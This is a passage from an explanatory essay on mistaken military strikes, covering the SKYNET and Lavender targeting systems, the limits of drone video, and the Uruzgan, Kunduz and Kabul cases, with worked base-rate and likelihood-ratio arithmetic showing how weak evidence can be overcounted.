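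Some accounts claimed much more than the evidence supports. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises an Ars Technica article that discussed the scoring errors alongside the 2,500 to 4,000 people whom American drones had killed since 2004. No document shows how many of those people SKYNET had flagged, if any. But so little of the programme is public that the lack of a documented link is weak reassurance. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata".

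### Lavender and the war in Gaza

The Israeli military reportedly carried out the check that SKYNET lacked, then relied on the result to bomb people. This account comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call that draws on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. All six served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023.

According to the officers, Lavender gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It based the scores on characteristics it had learned from known members. The officers did not list these characteristics, but a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples, such as being in a WhatsApp group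 with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The machine's inputs would include photos, social media connections, phone contacts and location data.

At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The officers said the army then gave sweeping approval to use the lists and stopped requiring anyone to look at the underlying intelligence on suspected junior militants.

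A 90 percent result from such a sample is a positive predictive value, so it should not be compared directly with SKYNET's false alarm rates. If 10 percent of the 37,000 people were wrongly flagged, that is 3,700 people. If Gaza had 40,000 militants, which is consistent with the Israeli military's own "tens of thousands", those 3,700 would be about 0.16 percent of everyone else in Gaza, almost the same as the false alarm rate of SKYNET's first forest. That rate would make one flag in 2,000 right in Pakistan, with 100 couriers, but could make nine in ten right in Gaza, mostly because militants were so much more common there.

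So the base-rate objection to SKYNET does not apply unchanged to Lavender, and a sample of several hundred is large enough to estimate a 90 percent share to within a few percentage points. The problems are what the checkers counted as correct and what happened afterwards.

Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting in it, so a person could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, and that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely enough to cover civil defence workers. Software trained on such examples will flag other people who communicate like civil servants. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted these people as correct identifications, and the true share of fighters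 would be below 90 percent.

The people the system learned from also differed from the people it was supposed to find. A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said that the army did not know who the junior operatives were because it had not routinely tracked them before the war. The known militants were presumably often more senior, or at least more conspicuous. In Woodcock and Rehak's *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their research on Lavender, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. This method starts from a few confirmed cases and treats everyone else as unknown, which is more sensible than assuming that everyone else is innocent. But similarity to the confirmed cases generally can't be turned into a trustworthy probability unless those cases resemble the hidden ones.

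The sample could also measure accuracy only at the threshold in use at the time. B. said that the army lowered the threshold for attack on days without enough targets, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police officers and civil defence staff. People added by lowering the threshold have lower scores, so a larger share of them should be wrongly marked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 percent of the first 20,000 names were right and that a lower threshold added 17,000 more, of which 60 percent were right. The full list would be about 76 percent right, with 8,800 people wrongly marked, but staff could still quote the 90 percent from the sample.

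Before a strike on a suspected junior militant, B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, for example from the sound of his voice. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a female target had to be a mistake, but the check could not show whether a male target was a civilian. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Any phone tracking can misidentify people in this way.

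Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, or just over two weeks for a hundred analysts working twelve-hour days. The longer check would have slowed the bombing considerably and might still not have established who someone was, but analysts would at least have had time to look at the evidence.

Some officers defended the system. One argued that in war there is no time to build a full case against every junior fighter, so an army has to accept a margin of error. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B.'s point about consistency is fair, and analysts working without Lavender might have done worse, though the article gives no error rate for them. But under earlier procedures, the army attacked the private homes of only a small number of senior militants, after a long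 process of checking, so Lavender should be compared partly with not bombing most of these homes at all. A wrong flag could kill a whole household. The officers said that the army usually struck marked men at home, often at night with their families there, and at first allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The article doesn't establish how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, so the 3,700 is not a count of people killed by mistake. Its sources also disagree about timing. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two before the army stopped it to save bombs. By the article's chronology, the sweeping approval came about two weeks into the war. Another source said the home-tracking system didn't take in everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later.

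### The Israeli military's reply and later evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account. In a reply to The Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. In a longer statement (IDF, 2024; last updated in October 2026), the IDF describes Lavender as a way to organise existing information about members of armed groups and denies that it is a list of people whom the army may attack. The IDF says its directives require an analyst to identify every target, an authorised intelligence officer to approve the identification, and a commander to assess the expected harm to civilians before deciding on the strike. It also says the tools make mistakes less likely.

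In this reply, the IDF denies that Lavender selects targets autonomously, but the officers did not claim that it does. They said a human approved each name, only very quickly. The disagreement is about whether analysts independently examined the evidence. The IDF cites its rules, while the officers describe what they did, and staff under pressure for more targets can spend just 20 seconds on an independent assessment that the rules require. The statement contains no figures on review time or accuracy that could settle the matter.

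The Israeli military's description of Lavender as a database doesn't mention scores. But in a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to footage that +972 Magazine obtained. He did not name Lavender, and he stressed that people made the final decisions. His account is still good evidence, from the military itself, that it had a system for scoring people, which databases don't usually do.

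Outside researchers have criticised the system but have not been able to audit it. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In an accompanying release, *Gaza* (2024), the organisation acknowledged that it could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how far the military combined them with other intelligence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, judges that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but that nobody can fully assess the reports unless the IDF opens its systems.

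The 20-second check may not have been the only one. Soldiers later told The Washington Post that they had obtained live photos of people in their homes and used face recognition to compare them with suspects in the Lavender database, according to TRT World's *How Israeli military's AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*. Where staff did this, it could have revealed that someone else had the suspect's phone, but it could not have shown that the man in the database was a militant. The IDF told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage", in a statement that the NZ Herald also carried.

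More testimony had emerged by late 2026, but still no independent measurement. Soldiers describe the army's methods in *Naza*, a documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor that won a prize at the Venice film festival in September. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher, and Rehak concluded in a June 2026 paper that the use of Lavender systematically violated international law. They acknowledge that they rely largely on journalists' anonymous sources, so their paper strengthens the legal argument more than the factual record. They also cite the arms company Elbit Systems' figure of 850,000 targets detected between October 2023 and the end of 2025. That figure is much too broad to use as a count of people Lavender marked, because it covers Lebanon as well as Gaza and apparently includes infrastructure.

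TRT Haber, a Turkish state news outlet, reported that a further investigation by the magazine that first described Lavender found that when a strike killed someone the software had flagged, the army recorded that person as a terrorist. If that is right, the records would show no false positives among the dead, however many there were. The hand-checked sample from October 2023, which the army has not published, would then remain the only known measurement of Lavender's accuracy.

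## What video from the air shows and what it hides

Drone video lets the people deciding on a strike watch whoever is carrying a tracked phone, which seems to solve the main problem with phone tracking. Human Rights Watch suggested armed drones for this reason after the failed strikes in Iraq. But people who rely on video can still misidentify someone they see, for example by taking a farmer for a fighter. They can also fail to see that civilians are there, perhaps because a family is indoors.

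Failure to detect civilians seems to be more common than misidentification. In *"Mistakes" in War* (2024), law professor Oona Hathaway and New York Times reporter Azmat Khan analysed the US military's own reviews of more than 1,300 reports of civilian harm from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. Khan had sued the Pentagon for the files. Misidentification was a factor in 4 percent of the cases the military accepted as credible, and failure to detect civilians was a factor in about 20 percent. At the sites the Times visited, the shares were 17 and 37 percent, and undetected civilians made up nearly three quarters of the dead and injured. The reporters could reach only some sites, so these figures may not hold for the whole air war.

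### What limits the picture

Zooming in shows more detail but less ground. If a video image is 640 pixels wide, about the width of standard-definition video, and covers 100 metres of ground from side to side, each pixel covers about 16 centimetres. A rifle 87 centimetres long is then five or six pixels long and less than one pixel wide, and looks much like a shovel. If the operator zooms in until the image is 20 metres across, the rifle is about 28 pixels long, but the crew sees only a twenty-fifth as much ground. Better cameras reduce this trade-off but do not remove it.

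Low resolution leads mainly to misidentification. In Gaza on 5 January 2009, Israeli forces saw five men holding firewood in a grainy drone image and mistook the wood for rocket-propelled grenades. They shelled the Al-Samouni family's house and killed 21 people. Low resolution can also hide a civilian completely. Before a strike in Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015, the US military saw someone drag an "unknown heavy object" into a building. A later review concluded that the object was a small person, probably a child.

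A narrow field of view can leave civilians outside the picture. On 16 July 2014, Israeli drone operators saw three or four figures run into a compound at Gaza harbour and identified them as Hamas operatives. The figures were boys aged 10 and 11. Two missiles killed four of them and injured four other children, whom the operators had apparently not seen. Krebs suggests that zooming in on the suspects kept the other children out of view.

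The steep viewing angle probably contributed to the misidentification of the boys, since a person's height is hard to judge from above. Israel's attorney general acknowledged that photographs from the ground clearly showed children, but a military expert who reviewed the aerial video said it was very difficult to tell that the figures were not adults. Yet a naval intelligence officer testified to a feeling that they had hit adults, because children and men run differently. If viewers can't tell boys from men in a video, their failure to see a boy is not evidence that the figures are men.

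Infrared cameras work at night because they record heat, but their images have no colour. This also causes misidentification, because the viewer can't make out a red emblem on a roof and may mistake a warm or cold patch for an object. Ordinary infrared cameras don't show people behind walls either.

The other mistake is failing to see civilians, mostly because roofs and trees hide them. About 100 members of the Al-Samouni family were sheltering in the house, where Israeli soldiers had ordered them to gather. In Iraq, the US-led coalition and its partners told residents to stay at home during the fighting, so a scan of the streets would find few civilians however many there were.

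A short look also misses people. In March 2017, the US military struck two supposed Islamic State (ISIS) headquarters in Tabqa, Syria, and killed ten civilians. It had only a minute of video of one site, counting footage from both before and after the strike, and less than two minutes of the other. If a family goes outdoors for one five-minute spell every hour, a one-minute look has only a 10 percent chance of catching them outside. Staff who had put the chance that a family lived there at 50 percent should lower it only to 47 percent after seeing an empty yard for a minute.

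Finally, video sent by satellite to a distant crew typically arrives a second or two late, and the weapon then takes time to reach the ground, so a civilian can enter the target area unseen. Someone walking covers about three metres in two seconds but about 40 metres during a 30-second bomb flight, so the weapon's flight time usually matters more than the transmission delay. More than half of the credible cases in Hathaway and Khan's files involved someone who entered the picture between launch and impact, but these cases accounted for only 10 percent of the casualties the military acknowledged.

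### Uruzgan, 2010

At 2.45 a.m. on 21 February 2010, three helicopters took off from a remote US base in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, according to *Under Afghan Skies (2)* by the geographer Derek Gregory (Geographical Imaginations, 2020). They were supporting a Special Forces search of the village of Khod. Before dawn, American aircraft noticed vehicles moving several kilometres away. The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. The military watched the vehicles for more than four hours, according to the introduction to *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011), which presents the official record of what the drone crew said.

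A crew in Nevada flew the Predator drone and controlled its camera. Analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same video and typed what they saw to the crew. The pilot radioed reports to an air controller in Khod, who worked for the ground force commander. The screeners could not speak to the controller, so the commander heard about their observations only if the pilot chose to pass them on.

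At about 5.14 a.m., the controller told the crew that the commander intended to destroy the vehicles and kill the people in them, according to transcript extracts that the anti-war writer Swanson reproduces. Nobody had positively identified a weapon. The commander waited another three and a half hours before attacking, but the crew spent that time looking for evidence to justify a strike he already wanted.

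The crew could see very little. The pilot asked whether one object was a rifle, in an exchange that Harper's (2017) also printed. The camera operator thought it might be a warm spot where a man had been sitting, and the pilot admitted he had hoped to "make a rifle out". The operator said he could recognise a rifle only when someone moved it, slung it over a shoulder or fired it. The crew also noticed cold patches on the passengers' chests. The pilot explained that Afghans had been wrapping things in their clothes to prevent identification, so by his reasoning seeing no weapon was as suspicious as seeing one.

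Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, which draws on the Army's investigation file, traces how reports changed as they moved between headquarters. At 5.34, the pilot and the camera operator thought they saw a man with a rifle, and the pilot reported a "possible rifle". Two minutes later, the log at the special operations headquarters in Kandahar recorded positive identification of 43 to 55 people carrying weapons. The commander also asked for aircraft in case fighting broke out, but the helicopter crews received the request as an emergency. Soon after 6.30, their leader reported trucks with heavy weapons and 35 to 50 Taliban closing on the Americans. More than an hour later, the Predator crew had still not seen a heavy weapon.

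### How the children became fighters

The crew was skeptical of reports of children. At 5.36, the screeners reported at least one child beside a vehicle, and soon afterwards two. The camera operator swore and doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not a rifle, and told the controller that there were two "possible" children. The word "possible" was not in the screeners' messages as an intelligence sergeant later read them to investigators, though the sergeant maintained that everything had been "possible" before the strike. When the crew saw what looked like a scuffle, the pilot reported the potential use of human shields without consulting the screeners.

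About two hours later, the pilot passed on a count of 21 men, no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers, and the crew guessed early teens, again without asking the screeners. The screeners then revised the count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

A survivor said that men and women both got out when the vehicles stopped for dawn prayers. The crew was watching through the drone's camera at the time, but treated the praying itself as a sign of the Taliban and did not recognise the women.

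### How the radio traffic became attached to the vehicles

The team in Khod heard talk on insurgents' radios of fighters gathering for an attack. This was good evidence that there were insurgents in the area, but not that they were in these vehicles. At 7.44, the controller said he suspected that one of two groups on the radio was in the vehicles. According to Geographical Imaginations, he and the commander had no way to check this.

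A coincidence had strengthened the suspicion. Shortly before 7 a.m., two American fighter jets flew over, the vehicles changed direction, and the controller heard people on the radio talking about stopping their movement. Any insurgents who could hear the jets might have said the same thing. Taking a bearing on the transmitter could have helped test whether the speakers were in the vehicles. Without that check, the radio traffic and the vehicles' movements seemed to support the same conclusion.

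After the jets passed, the vehicles were driving away from Khod. The main screener wrote at about 7.10 that they were leaving the area and were too far from the Americans to be outflanking them. The pilot never passed this on. He later told investigators that it was "conservative" to keep treating the vehicles as a threat, because doing so protected the troops. Protecting soldiers who may be about to come under attack is a reasonable concern, but it was also a reason to tell their commander about the disagreement.

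The commander believed the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes. Soon after 8 a.m., staff in Kandahar measured the straight-line distance as 12.8 kilometres. The vehicles had rarely exceeded 16 kilometres an hour earlier. At that speed, the distance would take 48 minutes to cover. They had since sped up, but would also have had to turn round.

In Kandahar, a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, watched the same video and advised that it showed no hostile act or intent. Cowan was also concerned that children were likely present. The staff decided to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles. The commander in Khod did not know of this plan. He said he had told Kandahar between 8.20 and 8.30 that he was about to authorise an attack, but investigators could not verify this because the transcripts of his reports stopped at 6.50.

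The helicopters attacked at 8.46. The Predator crew was puzzled that the survivors did not run. A few minutes later, a safety observer asked whether some of them were wearing burqas, and the pilot objected that the crew had identified everyone as male.

### What the investigation found

The death toll is uncertain. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) lists up to 23 killed and 12 injured. Swanson reports that survivors counted 23 dead, while the US military counted 15 or 16. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* notes that the US Army made 23 compensation payments to families of the dead, which supports the higher figure.

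Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, concluded that the Predator crew had reported inaccurately and had ignored or played down signs that the people were not an attacking force. He also blamed the command posts for failing to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles posed no threat. The US Air Force (2010) stressed that McHale had found problems in communication and decision-making among both ground and air units. General Stanley McChrystal, then the commander of NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two.

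McHale also recommended dropping the term "military-age male", which the crew had used constantly, because it had come to imply hostility. The video could show that someone looked like a man, but the term suggested that he was a fighter.

The screeners and Cowan reached more accurate conclusions than the crew from the existing video, though better cameras might still have prevented the strike, especially if they had revealed the women. Unlike the crew, the screeners had no part in carrying out the attack, and one of them told McHale that the crew's desire to engage targets got in the way of its assessments.

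### Kunduz, 2015

At 2.08 a.m. on 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and killed 42 patients and staff. The crew meant to hit a different building, which they believed the Taliban were fighting from. They had taken off in a hurry without the usual briefing, and the no-strike list had not fully loaded into the aircraft's systems. A communications failure then prevented an update in flight. According to Krebs, who draws on CENTCOM's investigation, without the missing data the system could not warn the crew that the hospital was on the list.

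The crew had moved further from the city because they thought they were under threat, which made their targeting system less accurate. When they entered the target's coordinates, the camera pointed at an empty field. They looked for a large building nearby and found the hospital, about 300 metres away. A later check of the coordinates led them to the correct building, so they asked troops on the ground to describe the target. The troops described a compound with an outer wall, several buildings and an arch-shaped gate. The hospital had a covered gateway, and after some discussion the crew decided that it matched the description.

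The description was weak evidence because many large compounds have walls and several buildings. A closer look at the hospital could confirm these features without showing that it was the right compound. The crew saw no weapons there, and the camera operator had voiced concern at seeing no hostile activity.

The infrared picture showed the building but not the red markings that could have identified it as a hospital. *Through the Drone Looking Glass*, Krebs's shorter essay for the Lieber Institute, refers to a red cross, but Krebs's full article, citing CENTCOM, identifies the marking as an MSF flag. A colour camera might not have helped much at two in the morning. The no-strike list would have worked in the dark without requiring the crew to interpret an image. CENTCOM disciplined sixteen people, and the military opened no criminal investigation.

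### How images shape military and legal judgement

Krebs's study examines four mistaken strikes: in Kunduz, on the Al-Samouni house, on the boys at Gaza harbour, and in Kabul in August 2021. It includes no experiment. Krebs chose only mistakes that the armed forces had acknowledged and admits that this leaves out successful decisions, so the study can show how such mistakes happen but not how often.

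The main argument is that people give a live picture more weight than other information, even when the other information is better. At the Al-Samouni house, officers could have learned from the ground battalion's messages that soldiers had sent a large family there. At Gaza harbour, the forces believed that a fence and a guarded gate kept civilians out of the compound, but they did not use the drone to check. Krebs attributes such mistakes partly to confirmation bias and the vividness of video. This is plausible, but investigation files rarely show what officers were thinking, and haste or poor communication could explain some of them.

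Krebs reviews experiments by other researchers that give the argument some support. Tal Oron-Gilad and Yisrael Parmet compared participants in a patrol exercise who had video from a robotic vehicle a few dozen metres ahead with participants who had none. Those with the video took longer to get their bearings and to respond to threats, and reported a heavier workload. John McGuirl, Nadine Sarter and David Woods ran a simulated emergency-command task in which participants received live aerial images as well as text and spoken messages. Nearly all missed important changes that were reported in the messages but not visible in the images.

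Krebs gives no sample sizes for either experiment, and neither involved a decision to bomb someone. In the patrol experiment, participants also used video from the ground while having to watch their own surroundings, which a drone crew in Nevada doesn't have to do. The command task is closer to the work of an operations centre, and its result is more worrying because participants had the missing information and still overlooked it.

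Images also affect how lawyers later judge a mistake. In the harbour case, Israel's attorney general applied the rule that commanders are judged on the information they had at the time, which here was the aerial picture. The rule can excuse a mistake because the picture was poor, even when the attackers chose to rely on it. The legal duty to take feasible precautions can address this problem, because it lets investigators ask why the attackers used no other source. Krebs found no explanation for why they used none in the harbour case.

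Better technology can also make the duty stricter. What is feasible depends on the equipment available, so a force with a drone overhead may have to use it to look for civilians.

### The case for watching longer

Many officers think aerial surveillance prevents far more mistakes than it causes. The Los Angeles Times article *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* reports that senior officers believe drones have vastly improved their ability to tell friend from foe. The argument is strong because a drone crew is in no physical danger and can watch for hours. The crew can cancel a strike when a child appears, or wait until a car has left a crowded street.

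The Hathaway and Khan files show that in many of the cases where the military failed to detect civilians, it had scanned the area for only a few seconds. After a strike in Mosul in September 2015 killed four civilians in two homes, reviewers concluded that more video might have revealed women and domestic activity. In another case, they recommended a second surveillance aircraft to watch for people approaching the target. The military had too few drones to do this routinely during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa.

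Aerial surveillance can also lead planners to reconsider a strike. In early 2017, shortly before a planned strike on a house that the military believed only ISIS used, someone spotted three children on the roof. The planners returned the target for review. The next day, they added the children to the casualty estimate but reclassified the house from sleeping quarters to a weapons factory, a more valuable target that could justify the strike despite the children. The strike went ahead. The New York Times later found that it had killed 12 civilians and saw no evidence of an ISIS target at the site.

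Waiting for civilians to leave a target area does not protect them if they live there. Before a strike on a suspected chemical weapons site in Mosul in March 2016, surveillance video showed ten children playing nearby. The military classified them as passers-by and planned to bomb at night to reduce the danger. One person at the review meeting argued that the children probably lived there and were most likely to be home at night. The military later accepted that the strike had killed ten children, and The New York Times counted 21 civilian dead.

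These files cover strikes that went ahead and led to reports of civilian harm, so they would not include a strike that a crew cancelled because it saw a family. Krebs's cases have the same bias, so both sources probably make surveillance look less useful than it is. To measure the benefit, the military would have to publish how many strikes it cancelled or delayed after seeing civilians, and compare civilian harm from similar strikes made after long and short observation. Without such figures, the claim that longer observation reduces harm rests mainly on reasoning, officers' experience and individual reviews.

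Watching for longer helps most in finding civilians who haven't yet been seen. A one-minute look will probably miss a family that goes outdoors for five minutes every hour, but an hour of continuous video with a clear view should show them. Extra hours help much less in telling fighters from civilians if the crew sees only things that both do. Suppose observers start with a 20 percent suspicion that the people they are watching are fighters. They then see ten such actions and wrongly treat each as 1.2 times as likely from a fighter as from a civilian. Their suspicion will rise to about 61 percent, even though they have learned nothing about who the people are.

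## Reading hostile intent into ordinary movements

People watching a drone feed rarely see anyone plant a bomb or fire a weapon. They usually have to infer intent from driving, parking, meeting people and carrying things. Their main tool for this is a pattern of life, a record of where a person sleeps, whom he meets and which buildings he visits. After days or weeks, analysts know what is normal for him and can notice when he departs from it. They also compare his movements with what the enemy did before earlier attacks and consider his contacts, so a man who leaves a bomb-maker's house becomes a suspect.

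Analysts who can watch a person for only a few hours can't learn what is normal for him, so they have to rely mostly on comparing his movements with earlier attacks. That comparison is weak, because most of what attackers do on the day of an attack is what other people do every day.

Once commanders suspect someone, they point their cameras at him, so they gather more evidence about him and little about anyone else. The suspicion also changes how they interpret what they see. They can reasonably think a box is more likely to contain explosives if the man loading it has just left a bomb-maker's house. But they shouldn't then count the box as further evidence against him, since their suspicion of him was the only reason to suspect the box. This is one way that confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, can mislead even careful people.

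### Kabul, 29 August 2021

In the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the courtyard of a house in the city, killing the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family. Ahmadi was a 43-year-old electrical engineer who worked for Nutrition and Education International, a Californian aid group.

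The day is unusually well documented. U.S. Central Command (2021) published the transcript of a press briefing at which its head, General Kenneth McKenzie, gave a timeline. New York Times reporters obtained security camera footage from Ahmadi's office and interviewed his colleagues and relatives for *In US Drone Strike, Evidence Suggests No ISIS Bomb*. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) describes 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's own investigation, which the newspaper got through a lawsuit.

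In the 36 hours before the strike, US commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, mostly from intercepted signals, and some of it conflicted. One of the most frequent details was that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla. Other intelligence pointed to a compound that ISIS-K planners were supposedly using. On the morning of 29 August, the military had as many as six Reaper drones available to watch it.

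| Time | What the military reported seeing | What Ahmadi was doing, from footage and interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 8.52 a.m. | A white Corolla stops at the suspect compound, and two men get out and receive a bag | Collecting his boss's laptop from the boss's home |
| 9.05 | The car picks up a third man, who has a bag | Giving a colleague a lift to work |
| 9.35 | The car reaches another compound and the men go in | Arriving at the aid group's office |
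| 11.19 | Three men unload bags and jugs, then drive away | Setting off with colleagues; he had brought empty water containers from home |
| 12.11 p.m. | The car stops at an office building for over an hour | Apparently at a police station, where colleagues asked the Taliban for permission to distribute food |
| 2.00 | The car returns to the second compound | Back at the office, where he fills the containers from a hose at 2.35 |
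| 3.47 | The car leaves with four men, after several men have loaded it with suspected explosives | Driving three colleagues home, with the water in the boot |
| 4.11 to 4.39 | The car drops off three men | Dropping off the colleagues |
| 4.51 | The car backs into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport | Arriving home |
| 4.53 | A Hellfire missile hits the car | |

The analysts found something suspicious at nearly every stage. The bag at the first stop stood out because the airport bomber had used a computer bag, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. At about the time the men unloaded the car, a new report arrived that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. Analysts judged from its "careful handling and size" that one package contained explosives, and described a later box as "gingerly loaded". They called the route "erratic" and thought it matched ISIS-K's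 instructions for avoiding security cameras, though a man driving his colleagues to work, to a meeting and then home would also take a roundabout route.

Lambert (2021) reports in *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* that the analysts also saw heavy, jug-like objects go into the boot and feared they were bomb materials. The military's own timeline shows jugs being unloaded from the same boot that morning. Someone who compared the two entries might have guessed that the men were fetching water. Ahmadi's neighbourhood had a water shortage, and he regularly filled containers at work. But a senior official told The New York Times that the drone team had not been aware of any water containers.

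US officials said they had intercepted messages between the car and the compound telling the driver to make several stops. They have not released the messages, so outsiders can't tell whether they were about another car or ordinary errands.

### The last two minutes

When Ahmadi backed into his courtyard, he was closer to the airport than he had been all day, and commanders worried that the car could reach it within minutes. One person told CENTCOM's investigators that by then, based on new intelligence, the attack was expected the next day instead. The strike team still feared losing the car, and it thought the courtyard walls would protect people in the street.

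The team took a man who closed the gate behind the car for an accomplice. One official told investigators that this was largely because someone had shut the gate so quickly and someone was running in the courtyard. The man who greeted the car was Ahmadi's cousin Naser, a former contractor for the US military. Matthieu Aikins, who reported on the strike for the Times, said in Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Drone Killed 10 Afghans, Including Aid Worker & 7 Kids* that the children of the house ran out every day to meet Ahmadi and climb into the car. The person running may therefore have been a child.

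A child was visible in the drone footage about two minutes before the launch, roughly when the car arrived. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who later reviewed the strike, said the child was "100 percent not obvious" and that nobody had noticed at the time. But Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that he also told the Times that four adults and two children were visible nine seconds before the launch. The CIA had its own drone overhead, and its analysts saw children, possibly in the car, but their warning did not reach the strike team in time.

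The team had not watched the house earlier in the day, so it did not know who lived there. It scanned the courtyard only quickly and reported two men, one in the car and one outside. The missile killed three men and seven children. The children were Faisal, 16; Farzad, 10; Arwin, 7; Benyamin, 6; Malika and Somaya, both 3; and Hayat, 2.

The fireball was larger than the strike team expected from a Hellfire, which strengthened the team's belief that the car had held explosives. CENTCOM later concluded that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car. Officials defended the strike for nearly three weeks before McKenzie admitted the mistake.

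### How ten weak signs can look like proof

McKenzie told reporters that over a day of watching "you begin to build probabilities", and attributed the decision to the "cumulative force" of the intelligence, the car's movements and its nearness to the airport. Combining weak evidence, as detectives and doctors often do, is sound only if each piece is given the right weight.

That weight is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is if the person is hostile with how probable it is if he is innocent:

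$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{hostile})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{innocent})}$$

If 40 percent of attackers and 20 percent of innocent drivers would carry a heavy container to their car during the hours that analysts watch them, the ratio of the two rates is 2. An observation with a ratio of 1 isn't evidence either way, however sinister it looks, and one with a ratio below 1 is evidence of innocence.

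Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If one driver in 1,000 is hostile, the odds that a particular driver is hostile start at 1 to 999. An analyst can combine independent observations by multiplying these odds by each observation's ratio.

Suppose that analysts make ten observations and judge each to be twice as likely if the driver is hostile. Ten doublings multiply the starting odds of 1 to 999 by 1,024, which raises the probability that the driver is hostile to about 51 percent. The probability is only 3 percent after five observations and 34 percent after nine, but four more after the tenth would take it to 94 percent. The case for hostility can therefore seem to strengthen very quickly near the end of a long watch.

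If innocent people behave in the same way, every ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.1 percent. It also barely rises if all ten readings depend on one assumption, such as that the first house belonged to ISIS-K. The bag is then suspicious because it came from the house, the loading because of the bag, and the man at the gate because of the driver. If the house is the wrong one, all ten readings lose their basis. They should count as a single observation, which doubles the odds once and raises the probability to 0.2 percent.

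The strike team had reason to start with a probability much higher than 1 in 1,000, because it had picked out the car at a place that intelligence had linked to an attack. The table therefore also shows results for a starting probability of 1 in 20.

| What the ten observations are really worth | Odds multiplied by | Starting at 1 in 1,000 | Starting at 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent signs, each with a ratio of 2 | 1,024 | 51% | 98% |
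| Nothing, because innocent people do the same things | 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| One sign, because all ten rest on one assumption | 2 | 0.2% | 9.5% |

All these numbers are assumptions, and nobody has published the probabilities the strike team had in mind. Under these assumptions, a team could begin with a sensible suspicion of 5 percent and end the day at 98 percent, when the evidence justified less than 10 percent.

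Analysts can easily make this mistake if they consider only the top half of the ratio. Their phrase for Ahmadi's route, "consistent with", means that an attacker might well drive that way, but it doesn't indicate how often commuters do. A former US official points out in the Just Security essay that Corollas are the most common cars in Afghanistan and often appear in threat reports from Kabul. If one in ten cars in the city were a white Corolla, twenty innocent visitors arriving separately by car at any address would include about two in white Corollas.

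Some of what the drones recorded should have lowered the suspicion. The car stopped at a Taliban checkpoint, which a driver preparing a bombing would have good reason to avoid, and the men spent hours in offices. Three observations, each half as likely from an attacker as from an innocent driver, would lower the 51 percent to 11 percent. In the parts of CENTCOM's investigation that Khan describes, analysts list the checkpoint among the car's movements, but there is no sign that they counted it in the driver's favour.

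The strike team did not know that the second compound was the office of an American aid group, which would have been far more useful to know than anything in another hour of video. If an attacker were a hundred times less likely than an innocent driver to spend the working day there, that fact alone would cut the probability that the driver was an attacker from 51 percent to about 1 percent. The team could have found it in a list of aid groups' addresses. The former official argues that, after twenty years in Kabul, the military either had no full list or had not given it to the people who needed it.

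### The right neighbourhood and the wrong house

The original intelligence was partly right. The morning after the strike, ISIS-K fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota. According to CENTCOM's investigation, the launch site was about 200 metres from where drones had first spotted Ahmadi.

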